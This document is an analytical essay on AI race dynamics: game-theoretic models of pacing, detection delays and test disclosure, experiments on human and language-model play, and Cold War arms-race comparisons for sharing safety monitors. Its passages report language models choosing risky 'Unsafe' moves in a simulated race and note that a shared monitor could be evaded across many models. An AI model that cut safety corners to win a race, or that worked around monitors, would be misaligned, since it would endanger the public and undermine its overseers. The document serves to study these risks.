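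Pauses matter too. In their earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a firm that stops development can never restart and that no safety threshold rises in the meantime. Only development is dangerous in this model, and firms that stop keep earning money from what they have built. If a firm's percentage gain from its own progress does not depend on how advanced its rival is, development continues until the hazard equals that gain.

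In this earlier model, a lower hazard can increase total risk. Suppose a year of progress raises profit by 20 percent. The hazard starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points with each year of development. The firms stop after two years, with an 18 percent probability of disaster. If a tool halves the hazard at every level of development, they continue for four years and the probability rises to 33 percent.

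Fudenberg and Koh's newer model also assumes that safety progress comes from outside the firms and uses none of their resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn instead assume, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving every firm more resources always makes advanced AI arrive sooner, and a shared tool that frees B's safety engineers might do the same. If firms respond to shared tools by doing less safety research themselves, g might not rise at all.

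However, the same model offers some hope for coordination. A firm that credibly commits to more safety and slower development gives its competitors reason to slow down too, as UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains.

The two races also differ in whether they end. In the race that Stafford and colleagues study, one state wins and the other loses, so a state that waits may lose everything at stake. Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete for profits that continue indefinitely, and a firm that falls behind earns less but can still catch up. If the first company to reach some level of AI could permanently shut out its rivals, pacing would be much harder to sustain.

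The model also assumes that only the more advanced firm affects the hazard, so a leader can let its rival catch up without adding to the danger. This leaves out one of the main reasons to share a monitor, which is that B's weaker AI model may be more dangerous than A's because B's filter is poor.

The pacing strategy requires each firm to see what the other is doing and respond. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tended to follow their rival's last move. The paper also reports a simulation in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. When the maximum risk from unsafe play was 10 percent, the most successful strategy was to play Unsafe every time. At 90 percent, it was to start with Safe and then respond to the opponent's moves.

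This fits the idea that lower danger undermines mutual restraint, although a much noisier version of the simulation matched the participants' choices better. In the experiment, the danger was private to each participant, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model share it.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader might also persuade its rival to leave the race by offering it technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models such a bargain between two states. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building weapons with it.

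In each period, a state can pay for research, which may lead to a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery is useful in itself, and one of them will be transformative AI, but neither state knows in advance which one. The first state to reach transformative AI gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both resume racing. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first. Accidents also become less frequent, because only one state does research and the other uses technology that the leader has already tested.

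The bargain depends on how far ahead the leader is. A laggard that is close behind has a good chance of winning and may prefer to race, while a leader that is far ahead has little to fear and may prefer to keep its discoveries to itself. In one example, the loss from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it in each period, and the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather not share.

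Higher stakes can make agreement easier. If losing were only a quarter as bad as in this example, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would never offer it because it would have less to lose from a race.

States can sometimes reach agreement even when the gap between them is large. If ordinary discoveries are not very valuable, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If accidents are costly, even a leader that is far ahead may share technology to stop the laggard's dangerous research. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, both states race regardless of the gap.

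If the leader offers the laggard cash instead of technology, the deal can fail. The laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. Regular payments can fail because the gap grows while only the leader does research, and once the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may resume racing before it is too late, so the leader may decide not to pay at all. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only cash works, and cases in which technology sharing works even though the leader cannot check whether the laggard is doing secret research.

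One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a treaty that let others keep theirs, and some could probably have built a bomb within a few years. The final treaty promised these countries access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries are now capable of developing nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

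Stafford and Trager acknowledge that security guarantees from allies also helped, and that some historians do not see the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint. Some studies they cite found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Civilian nuclear help may therefore have been safer when it came with conditions.

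For AI companies, the bargain would require much more of B than pacing does, because B would have to give up trying to build the most advanced models. A monitor alone is unlikely to persuade B to do that, but it might be enough for a smaller concession, such as the agreed testing period suggested earlier. However, B could keep using a finished monitor after breaking the agreement. A would have more influence if it offered regular updates that B needed for each new model, because it could withhold them if B broke its promise.

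## What shared tests reveal about who is ahead

A monitor that A gives to B may give B some idea of what A's model can do, but an evaluation lets the two developers compare their models directly. Suppose A believes it is well ahead. Both developers then run the same test, and A scores 70 to B's 68. Neither model has changed, but A may now cut short its safety checks to protect a lead that is smaller than it thought. If B had scored 40, A might have decided that it had time for another month of checks.

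A shared test can make a race safer or more dangerous depending on the scores, and developers have to decide whether to share the test before they know the scores.

### Close rivals and distant ones

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model this problem for two states, and in a summary of the work Emery-Xu and colleagues apply it to AI companies. As in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each competitor's performance k is its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. The first competitor wins with probability

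e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. Suppose two competitors are equally capable and one of them lowers its safety level by 0.1. It then wins 55 percent of the time if m is 2, 65 percent if m is 6 and 73 percent if m is 10.

The table shows the results of these equations when both capabilities are public and each competitor considers losing as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1). A gap of 1 means the leader could take complete precautions and still match a rival that takes none.

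| Decisiveness (m) | Capability gap | Leader's safety level | Laggard's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 15% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 58% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 18% |

A wide gap makes the race much safer, but only because the leader becomes more careful. The laggard takes fewer precautions than in a close race, though it seldom wins. Decisiveness matters most when the competitors are evenly matched. With an enmity of 1, their safety level is then 2/m, so they take complete precautions if m is 2 or less and almost none if m is very high.

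If each competitor knows only its own capability, public information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In an extreme race where the better performer always wins, the maximum capability µ is 4 and enmity is 1, a competitor with a capability of at least 2 takes complete precautions, because the extra risk would outweigh the benefit of extra speed. Disaster is possible only if both competitors are below 2, which happens one time in four, and its average probability is 8 percent. If capabilities are public, disaster is possible whenever the competitors' capabilities differ by less than 1, which happens 44 percent of the time, and its average probability is 23 percent.

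When luck matters more, close rivals have less reason to cut corners, so public capabilities become less dangerous. The main drawback of secrecy remains, because a weak competitor still can't tell whether its rival is far ahead or just as weak. It therefore keeps taking risks, and in a less decisive race it sometimes wins. In the main simulation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, secrecy is more dangerous than publicity when m is below about 6, and less dangerous above that.

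If competitors don't even know their own capability, the race is always at least as safe as when each knows only its own. A competitor that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners would help it.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields, where researchers don't know which ideas will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Leading AI models fit both descriptions to some extent. Many are larger or better-trained versions of their predecessors, but a new training method can still change who is ahead.

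Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and greatly increased its spending. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing test results could be safe for years and then become dangerous.

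### If the loser can also cause a disaster

The laggard's low safety levels in the table do little harm because only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, since a trailing competitor may run dangerous tests of its own. Each competitor then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. In a fully decisive race with µ and enmity at 1, in which nobody knows any capabilities, both competitors choose a safety level of 0.5 if only the winner's precautions affect the risk. If both competitors' precautions affect it equally, they choose 0.25, and the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

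In this case, Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively suggest that policymakers pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader, because the leader now has more reason to neglect its own precautions. This suggestion doesn't settle who should get A's monitor, because competitors in the model must give up performance to gain safety, while a monitor provides some safety without reducing performance.

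### What the Cold War cases show

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with several historical races. In 1957 the Soviet Union showed what it could do by launching Sputnik, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit four months later. This fits the model's prediction that close rivals compete harder when they can see each other's progress.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use long-range missiles as an example of the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many they had, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that honest disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so learning that it was far ahead evidently did not make it stop. The paper's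 cases illustrate its model but are too few and too different from one another to test it.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

A test can show who is ahead and whether a rival is still advancing. Fudenberg and Koh study the second in *Racing to Ruin*, their earlier model, in which a firm that stops can never restart.

In the paper's numerical example, if one unit of time is a year, racing raises a firm's profit by about 65 percent a year and cuts its rival's by about 22 percent. A year of racing has a 63 percent probability of disaster. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop immediately in every equilibrium. Once firm A has stopped, firm B no longer has to worry about A getting ahead, and the danger outweighs what B would gain from further progress, so B stops too. A can foresee this, so it can safely stop first.

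If the news takes time to reach B, B keeps advancing after A stops, which reduces A's profit and prolongs the danger. With a long enough delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and if both developers race forever, disaster is eventually certain.

Detection prevents endless racing if its average delay is shorter than the critical delay, (λ − α + β)/(rα). Here λ is the hazard, r is the discount rate, and a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α while its rival's lowers it at rate β. With λ at 1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and r at 0.1, the critical delay is 15 years, so even slow detection would prevent endless racing. It falls to three years if the firms discount the future at 50 percent a year instead of 10. If the discount rate stays at 10 percent but the hazard falls to 0.55, the critical delay is six years, so a tool that makes the technology less dangerous also makes fast detection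 more important.

Fast detection also has a limited drawback. Each firm would like the other to stop first, so both may continue for a while after they should have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that this extra time shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

### When better information makes matters worse

So far each firm has been sure that its rival would behave rationally. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be a firm that never stops. In that case, two rational firms can avoid disaster if both stop on a date that each expects the other to keep, or if one stops first, hoping that the other follows, and the other does.

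Getting news of a rival's progress sooner makes it harder for firms to stop racing together. A firm that doubts its rival can keep racing past the agreed date until it has proof that the rival has stopped. Waiting is more tempting when proof would take months rather than years, because the dangerous race would continue for less time. If both firms wait, neither stops. But faster news also makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

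Suppose each firm in the earlier example puts the odds that its rival is rational at only 9 to 100, a chance of about 8.3 percent. The outcome then depends on the average delay as follows:

- If it is more than about 28 months, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.
- If it is between about 7 and 28 months, two rational firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- If it is less than about 7 months, stopping first can pay, and rational firms may stop.

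Shortening the detection delay from three years to one would therefore remove the only safe equilibrium, while shortening it to three months would make a safe equilibrium possible again. Even with instant detection, the firms might not stop, because the model only caps the probability that two rational firms race forever at 30 percent. If each firm thought its rival was equally likely to be rational or not, and news took a year, the cap would be about 1.5 percent.

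In this example, better information hurts before it helps only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 percent. That range depends on the values chosen for profit and danger, so the example doesn't show how common the problem would be. But it suggests that a small improvement in transparency could sometimes be worse than none, and that a modest gain in trust may achieve more than much faster detection.

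### Models that rivals can't see yet

Public tests usually measure released models, but a company's strongest model may still be unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay before release to their later model of the race, in which firms can limit their progress to match a rising safety threshold. With the delay, a new capability stays hidden and earns the firm nothing until the firm deploys it after a fixed lag.

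A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead before its rival can respond. If safety progresses at half the firms' top speed, as in the model's earlier example, each year of lag gives the cheating firm a lead equal to six months of full-speed development. The rival then starts racing too, but it can't undo that lead. The threat of a race therefore deters cheating only if the lag is short enough.

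The table gives the longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing in equilibrium. It uses their formula and the earlier numbers for profit and discounting, with one unit of time equal to ten years.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5.5% a year | 5 months |
| 6% a year | 11 months |
| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 9% a year | 6 years |
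| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

A shared monitor and a shared test may therefore work best together. If a monitor cut the hazard from 9 to 6 percent a year, two firms that keep their models hidden for two years could no longer sustain pacing, but they could if an evaluation of their unreleased models shortened that lag to a few months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside the companies to do this.

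Shortening the lag never hurts in this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, because neither firm suspects the other of being irrational and a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival cheats. A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so they could still race even with excellent information about each other.

The model also assumes that a hidden capability is harmless and useless until release. Real companies use unreleased AI systems for their own research, so they can benefit from them, or cause an accident with them, before a rival knows they exist. This early benefit makes secret racing more attractive than the table implies.

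### How people raced when they could see the score

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, both players always knew who was ahead. After each round they saw both players' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

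In each round, each player earned 1 point if both played Safe and 2 if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the winner's prize of 100 points, worth £2. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players didn't know in advance when the race would end.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the rates of unsafe play were almost identical. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices in the race. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who chose riskier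 gambles did not play Unsafe significantly more often.

The finding in the paper's title came from later, exploratory analyses. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. In a simpler analysis that held the effect of position constant across situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

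The evidence that people copied their rival's last choice is stronger. The copying was clear in all the main analyses that tested it, but fell just short of statistical significance in the one the researchers had planned in advance. This suggests that when developers share tests, news of a rival's carelessness may influence them more than news of its score. If A learns from a shared test that B has dropped a safeguard, A may drop one too, even if A is well ahead.

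The experiment can't show whether visible scores made people more reckless, because every group could see the scores. A direct test of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model would need to hide the scores from some pairs and vary how much luck decides the race.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared seven of them with the human participants. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent.

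Even a model that matched the human average did not necessarily play like a person. Pham and colleagues sorted the games by the players' moves and positions and found 11 common patterns. All 11 occurred among people, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. This may be partly because the models played against copies of themselves, while each person played against a stranger.

The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

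In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when it was last and 63 percent when it was leading.

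It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed test to one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that asked it to update the state of the race after a move. In a separate test, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q could change its play, depending on which letter stood for which choice. The larger models may have understood the game better, but the researchers did not give them the same detailed test.

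These results are a reason not to use language models in place of people, let alone company boards, to predict how rivals would react to a shared test. They would matter more directly if companies let AI agents make development decisions, since two companies with the same test results might then respond differently just because they use different models.

### Publishing a test, its results or access to a model

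If A publishes only a test, B can run it privately and learn how strong its own model is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of the race, when a developer learns its own capability, the race never becomes safer and can become more dangerous. In practice the effect is probably small, because developers already run many tests on their own models. Outsiders can also use a published test to compare all released models, whether or not the developers want them to. Rivals still learn nothing about unreleased models, and since outsiders already publish many such comparisons, one more may not change anyone's plans.

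Publishing results reveals more, especially if they cover an unreleased model. How much they reveal about who is ahead depends on what the test measures. Ren and colleagues found that more generally capable models nearly always had more knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so publishing scores for that knowledge is almost the same as publishing a capability ranking. Scores for resisting disguised harmful requests were only weakly related to capability, so developers could compare those without learning much about who is ahead.

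Giving a rival access to the model itself reveals the most. The rival can run its own tests, including ones the developer would rather avoid, and check whether published scores were accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. Access can also show how a model's safeguards work and where they fail. This may help both developers improve their safeguards, but it could also lower standards if people copy careless rivals, as they did in the experiment.

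A published score gives information about both a rival's strength and whether it has slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, knowing whether the rival has slowed down allows firms to stop or pace together. Knowing the rival's strength can provoke close rivals in a decisive race. An outside evaluator working inside both companies could confirm that each was keeping to an agreed pace without telling either the other's score. None of these models includes such an arrangement, and it would work only if both companies trusted the evaluator and neither could hide a model from it.

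### What the games leave out about real firms

In these models a competitor's capability is a single number, and information about it is accurate. Real tests measure different skills, so one developer may lead in programming and another in biology, and each may consider itself ahead. Developers can also train towards a test, which raises their scores more than their systems' general ability. A rival that trusts such a score may hurry to catch up when it isn't behind.

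Companies also choose what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues take the level of secrecy as given and leave voluntary disclosure to later research. A company that is ahead may publish its scores to attract customers or discourage rivals, while one that is behind may stay silent or exaggerate, as Soviet leaders did. If companies publish only good results, they will all seem to be doing well, and the race will look closer than it is. An agreement to publish all results would prevent this, but it would also reveal when the race really is close.

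Investors, customers and regulators also see the results, but these games don't include them. A high score can bring in money that speeds up the leader, and a low score can make investors demand faster progress, so publishing results could speed up development even if rivals ignored each other's scores. Public safety results could also slow development if customers avoid the least safe models or a regulator intervenes.

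Each participant in the experiment had two minutes per round to decide, playing an anonymous opponent for small, private stakes. Company leaders make such decisions over months, with advisers and some chance to talk to their rivals.

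## Where the comparison with a military arms race fails for software

Missile defence is threatening only under particular conditions, and a safety monitor shared among AI developers does not meet most of them. The worry that sharing a monitor could provoke rivals and feed a race comes partly from the Cold War. In the 1960s, many strategists argued that a system for shooting down nuclear missiles would lead the other side to build more missiles.

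### How one side's protection threatens the other

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of the security dilemma, in which one side's measures for its own safety make the other side feel less safe and respond. A householder who puts bars on the windows doesn't alarm the neighbours. But a British navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever Britain intended. No authority can make states keep their promises, so each has to judge the others largely by what their weapons could do.

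Two conditions determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't cross a border, so a state that relies on fortresses can protect itself without threatening its neighbours. The other is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a state can offset each dollar of a rival's attacking forces for less than a dollar, defence has the advantage, and all states can be fairly secure at once. Jervis combines the two conditions into four cases.

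| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive weapons look like defensive ones | Most dangerous: arms races are likely, and striking first pays | There is a security dilemma, but all states may still be secure enough |
| Offensive weapons look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning | Most stable |

Europe before the First World War came close to the most dangerous case. Its leaders thought attack had a large advantage, and they saw little difference between arming to attack and arming to defend. They were wrong about attack, because trenches and machine guns favoured defence, but by the time this became clear their belief had helped to cause an arms race and a rush to mobilise.

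### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist, expressed mutual arming as a pair of equations in *Generalized Foreign Politics* (1939). If x and y are what two rivals spend on arms, then each year

change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constants g and h stand for grievances and ambitions that would make each side arm even if the other had no weapons. When these are positive, spending settles at a stable level if ab is greater than kl, and otherwise it keeps growing. (Richardson treated the changes as continuous, but yearly steps make the arithmetic easier.)

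In this example, two identical rivals each spend $10 billion, a and b are 0.5, and g and h are $4 billion. If k and l are 0.3, each side adds $3 billion in the first year because of its rival and $4 billion because of its grievances, and cuts $5 billion because of the cost, so its spending rises to $12 billion. The table compares this case with one in which k and l are 0.6.

| Year | Each side's spending, weaker reaction (0.3) | Each side's spending, stronger reaction (0.6) |
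|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $12 billion | $15 billion |
| 5 | $16.7 billion | $40.5 billion |
| 10 | $18.9 billion | $89.7 billion |
| 20 | $19.9 billion | $296 billion |

In the stable case, k divided by a is 0.6, so each side eventually answers an extra dollar of its rival's spending with 60 cents. The rival answers those 60 cents with 36, and the responses shrink toward zero. In the runaway case the ratio is 1.2, so each response is larger than the one before. Jervis describes the stable process as one in which defence has the advantage, so a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival added. He thinks Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well because states then adjusted their military budgets sharply in response to one another's.

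Richardson warned that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think, but they can still separate two ways a shared monitor could speed up a race. It could change k and l, which measure how strongly developers A and B react to each other's spending on capability research, or a and b, which measure how much cost restrains their own spending. If A shares a monitor with B, B has no new reason to fear A, so k and l need not change. But the monitor makes each new model cheaper to release safely, which could lower a and b. If these fall from 0.5 to 0.4 while k and l stay at 0.3, the stable level of spending doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion. If they fall to 0.3, there is no stable level. A shared tool could therefore speed up a race by lowering the safety tax, without creating a security dilemma. The equations leave out accidents, so they can't show whether the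 faster race would be more dangerous.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were approaching the point where each could destroy the other's cities even after a surprise attack. This ability, called second-strike capability, gave both a strong reason not to attack. It also reversed the usual meaning of defence. As Jervis explains, missiles aimed at cities were defensive because a state could credibly threaten to use them only in retaliation, while a shield over cities was offensive because it let a state attack with less fear of retaliation.

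Suppose a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each and expects 50 to survive a surprise attack. It believes that 40 warheads landing on its enemy's cities would be enough to deter such an attack. If the enemy builds a shield that can stop 30 warheads, only 20 would get through, too few to deter an attack. If the country then puts three warheads on each missile, the 50 surviving missiles would carry 150 warheads, and 120 would get through. The country can deter an attack again, but it now has 300 warheads and could use them to destroy the enemy's missiles first, which gives the enemy a new reason to arm.

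Something like this seems to have happened in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow. The United States developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, said in 1967 that MIRVs would exhaust Soviet defences. The first missile with MIRVs, Minuteman III, entered service in 1970 with three warheads. The submarine-launched Poseidon followed in 1971 and could carry up to 14.

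The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted the United States and the Soviet Union to two small missile defence sites each. An accompanying agreement limited missile launchers but not MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can be aimed at separate targets). The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs a few years later. Green and Long note in the Stimson Center's *The Lure & Pitfalls of MIRVs* that the launcher limits gave MIRV programmes additional impetus. By the end of the Cold War, each superpower had deployed more than 10,000 warheads.

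According to a review in South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series*, the Russian analysts Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that the United States developed MIRVs to counter the early Soviet ABM programme, and that this put pressure on the Soviet Union to develop them too.

### What historians dispute

It is much less certain that Soviet missile defence caused the United States to build MIRVs. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* collects the conflicting reasons that officials and strategists gave at the time. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress in 1969 that MIRVs were a hedge against Soviet defences. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger went further, saying that the United States would not deploy them if there were no ABM systems. His claim is hard to reconcile with the timing, because the ABM Treaty had already limited Soviet defences for two years and the United States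 was still deploying MIRVs.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter denied that MIRVs were a reaction to missile defences. He argued that several warheads falling around a single target would have been enough to overwhelm such defences, and that aiming the warheads separately was useful for hitting many scattered targets. An official answer to Congress, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, partly supports him. Planners in 1961 and 1962 found that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles, so they looked for ways to split each missile's payload. They realised only later that the same idea would work against missile defences.

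According to a classified 1976 history described in the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, the expected benefits of MIRVs included a better first-strike capability. The history also acknowledges that MIRVs "probably contributed to an escalation of the arms race", because Soviet leaders could see them as preparation for a first strike. This supports the later part of the chain, from American MIRVs to Soviet ones, better than the earlier part.

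In *The Origins of MIRV*, York traces the weapon to several military requirements and lines of research, which increasingly exchanged people and ideas. York thinks that removing any one of them would have left the result about the same. Green and Long put more weight on international politics. They argue that US leaders wanted to be able to destroy protected Soviet missiles because they believed allies and enemies watched the nuclear balance closely. In a 2016 follow-up on Arms Control Wonk, Krepon also names the Soviet challenge and the wish to target enemy weapons as the main causes, and says technology mostly explains the timing. On this evidence, Soviet missile defence helped justify MIRVs, but the United States would probably have built them anyway.

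Some critics reject the idea that American weapons programmes drove Soviet ones. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, found no evidence that the Soviet Union held back when the United States did. They quote Harold Brown, a later Defense Secretary: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". They also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which concluded that the Soviet Union responded to American technical advances, but that the number of weapons it built depended mainly on the needs of its own arms industry.

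Trachtenberg and colleagues support US nuclear modernisation and draw many of their witnesses from former officials who worked on it. They still accept that the US and the Soviet Union influenced each other. An official history that they quote similarly found "complex patterns of mutual influence", which no general theory of action and reaction could explain. Neither country built a nationwide missile defence during the 30 years the ABM Treaty was in force, which suggests that restraint works better when both sides agree to it.

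This history weakens the case for A withholding a monitor from B. If B's pace depends on its own investors and research plans, A may not slow B down by withholding it.

### A missile shield and a shared monitor

An American missile shield threatened the Soviet Union because Soviet safety depended on being able to destroy American cities. An AI developer's safety does not depend on a rival's model being dangerous. If developer A's monitor stops criminals from using A's model in cyberattacks, developer B loses no protection, and if A gives B a copy, B gains some. A private monitor might still take customers from B by making A's product more attractive, but A gives up that advantage when it shares the monitor.

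Sharing a missile shield would not have made it harmless. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan offered to share a planned American missile defence with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even share milking machines. Even if Gorbachev had believed Reagan and both countries had built shields, each country's deterrent would have been weaker. A shield that can't stop a full attack may still stop the few missiles an enemy has left after a surprise attack, so the country that struck first would have benefited most.

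Jervis's first condition, whether others can tell defence from offence, depends on the tool. An input classifier is much like a fortress, because B can't use it to attack A. A program that finds weaknesses in software is more ambiguous, since it helps owners repair them and attackers exploit them. Even a purely defensive tool can support a bolder plan. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles. B might likewise release a riskier model because it has A's classifier. That is risk compensation, though, and it can happen even if neither developer sees the other's defences as a threat.

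The second condition, the balance of costs, looks very different for software. Each interceptor can destroy at most one warhead, so a country has to buy more interceptors to stop more warheads, and an attacker can overwhelm the shield by adding cheap warheads. Developer A can give its monitor to ten developers for little more than the cost of giving it to one, and the monitor can keep blocking requests after the first. Developers still have to pay for the computing power to run it and may have to adapt it to their own models.

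Attackers can copy software too. If ten developers use the same monitor, someone who finds a way around it may be able to misuse all ten models, so each developer would benefit from adding its own checks. But the developers are on the same side against attackers. When one of them finds and fixes the weakness, the others can use the fix, whereas improving one country's interceptors only makes its rival's missiles less effective.

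Falling behind is also less dangerous for a company than it can be for a state. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma, because a state that trusts the wrong rival may lose its independence. A company that makes the same mistake may lose customers and talented researchers, and if it fails, its staff can work elsewhere and its customers can buy from someone else. Companies in the same country can also rely on courts, so one can share its safety monitor under a contract and sue if the recipient breaks the terms.

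Companies fail much more easily than countries do. A developer that depends on investors may not survive a year of disappointing models, so its leaders may take risks that a financially secure company would avoid. This can produce a dangerous race for customers even if nobody fears an attack.

A missile shield also protects a country only from its enemies, while a monitor can catch both outsiders who misuse the developer's own model and harmful actions the model takes without being asked. Developer A benefits when developer B has a monitor, because an accident at B could harm A's customers or lead governments to restrict both companies. The closest nuclear equivalent of a monitor is therefore a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a country's own weapons.

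### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, after members of Congress found American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe with very little protection against unauthorised use. The US government wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a nuclear war. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, partly for Soviet listeners.

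Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines when states share nuclear safety technology with rivals. Ding argues that sharing depends largely on how complex the technology is, and not only on whether a state wants its rival to be safer. For a simple lock, the rival may need only a description of the idea. More complex systems require practical knowledge that is hard to write down, so experts from both countries have to work together closely. They risk revealing secrets about their weapons and usually need to build trust first.

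In the 1990s American and Russian weapons scientists built relationships and worked together to protect Russian weapons and nuclear materials. In the same decade, the United States declined to share permissive action links (locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons) with China. After 2001 it helped Pakistan with nuclear security but did not share its own advanced locks. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American equipment would contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

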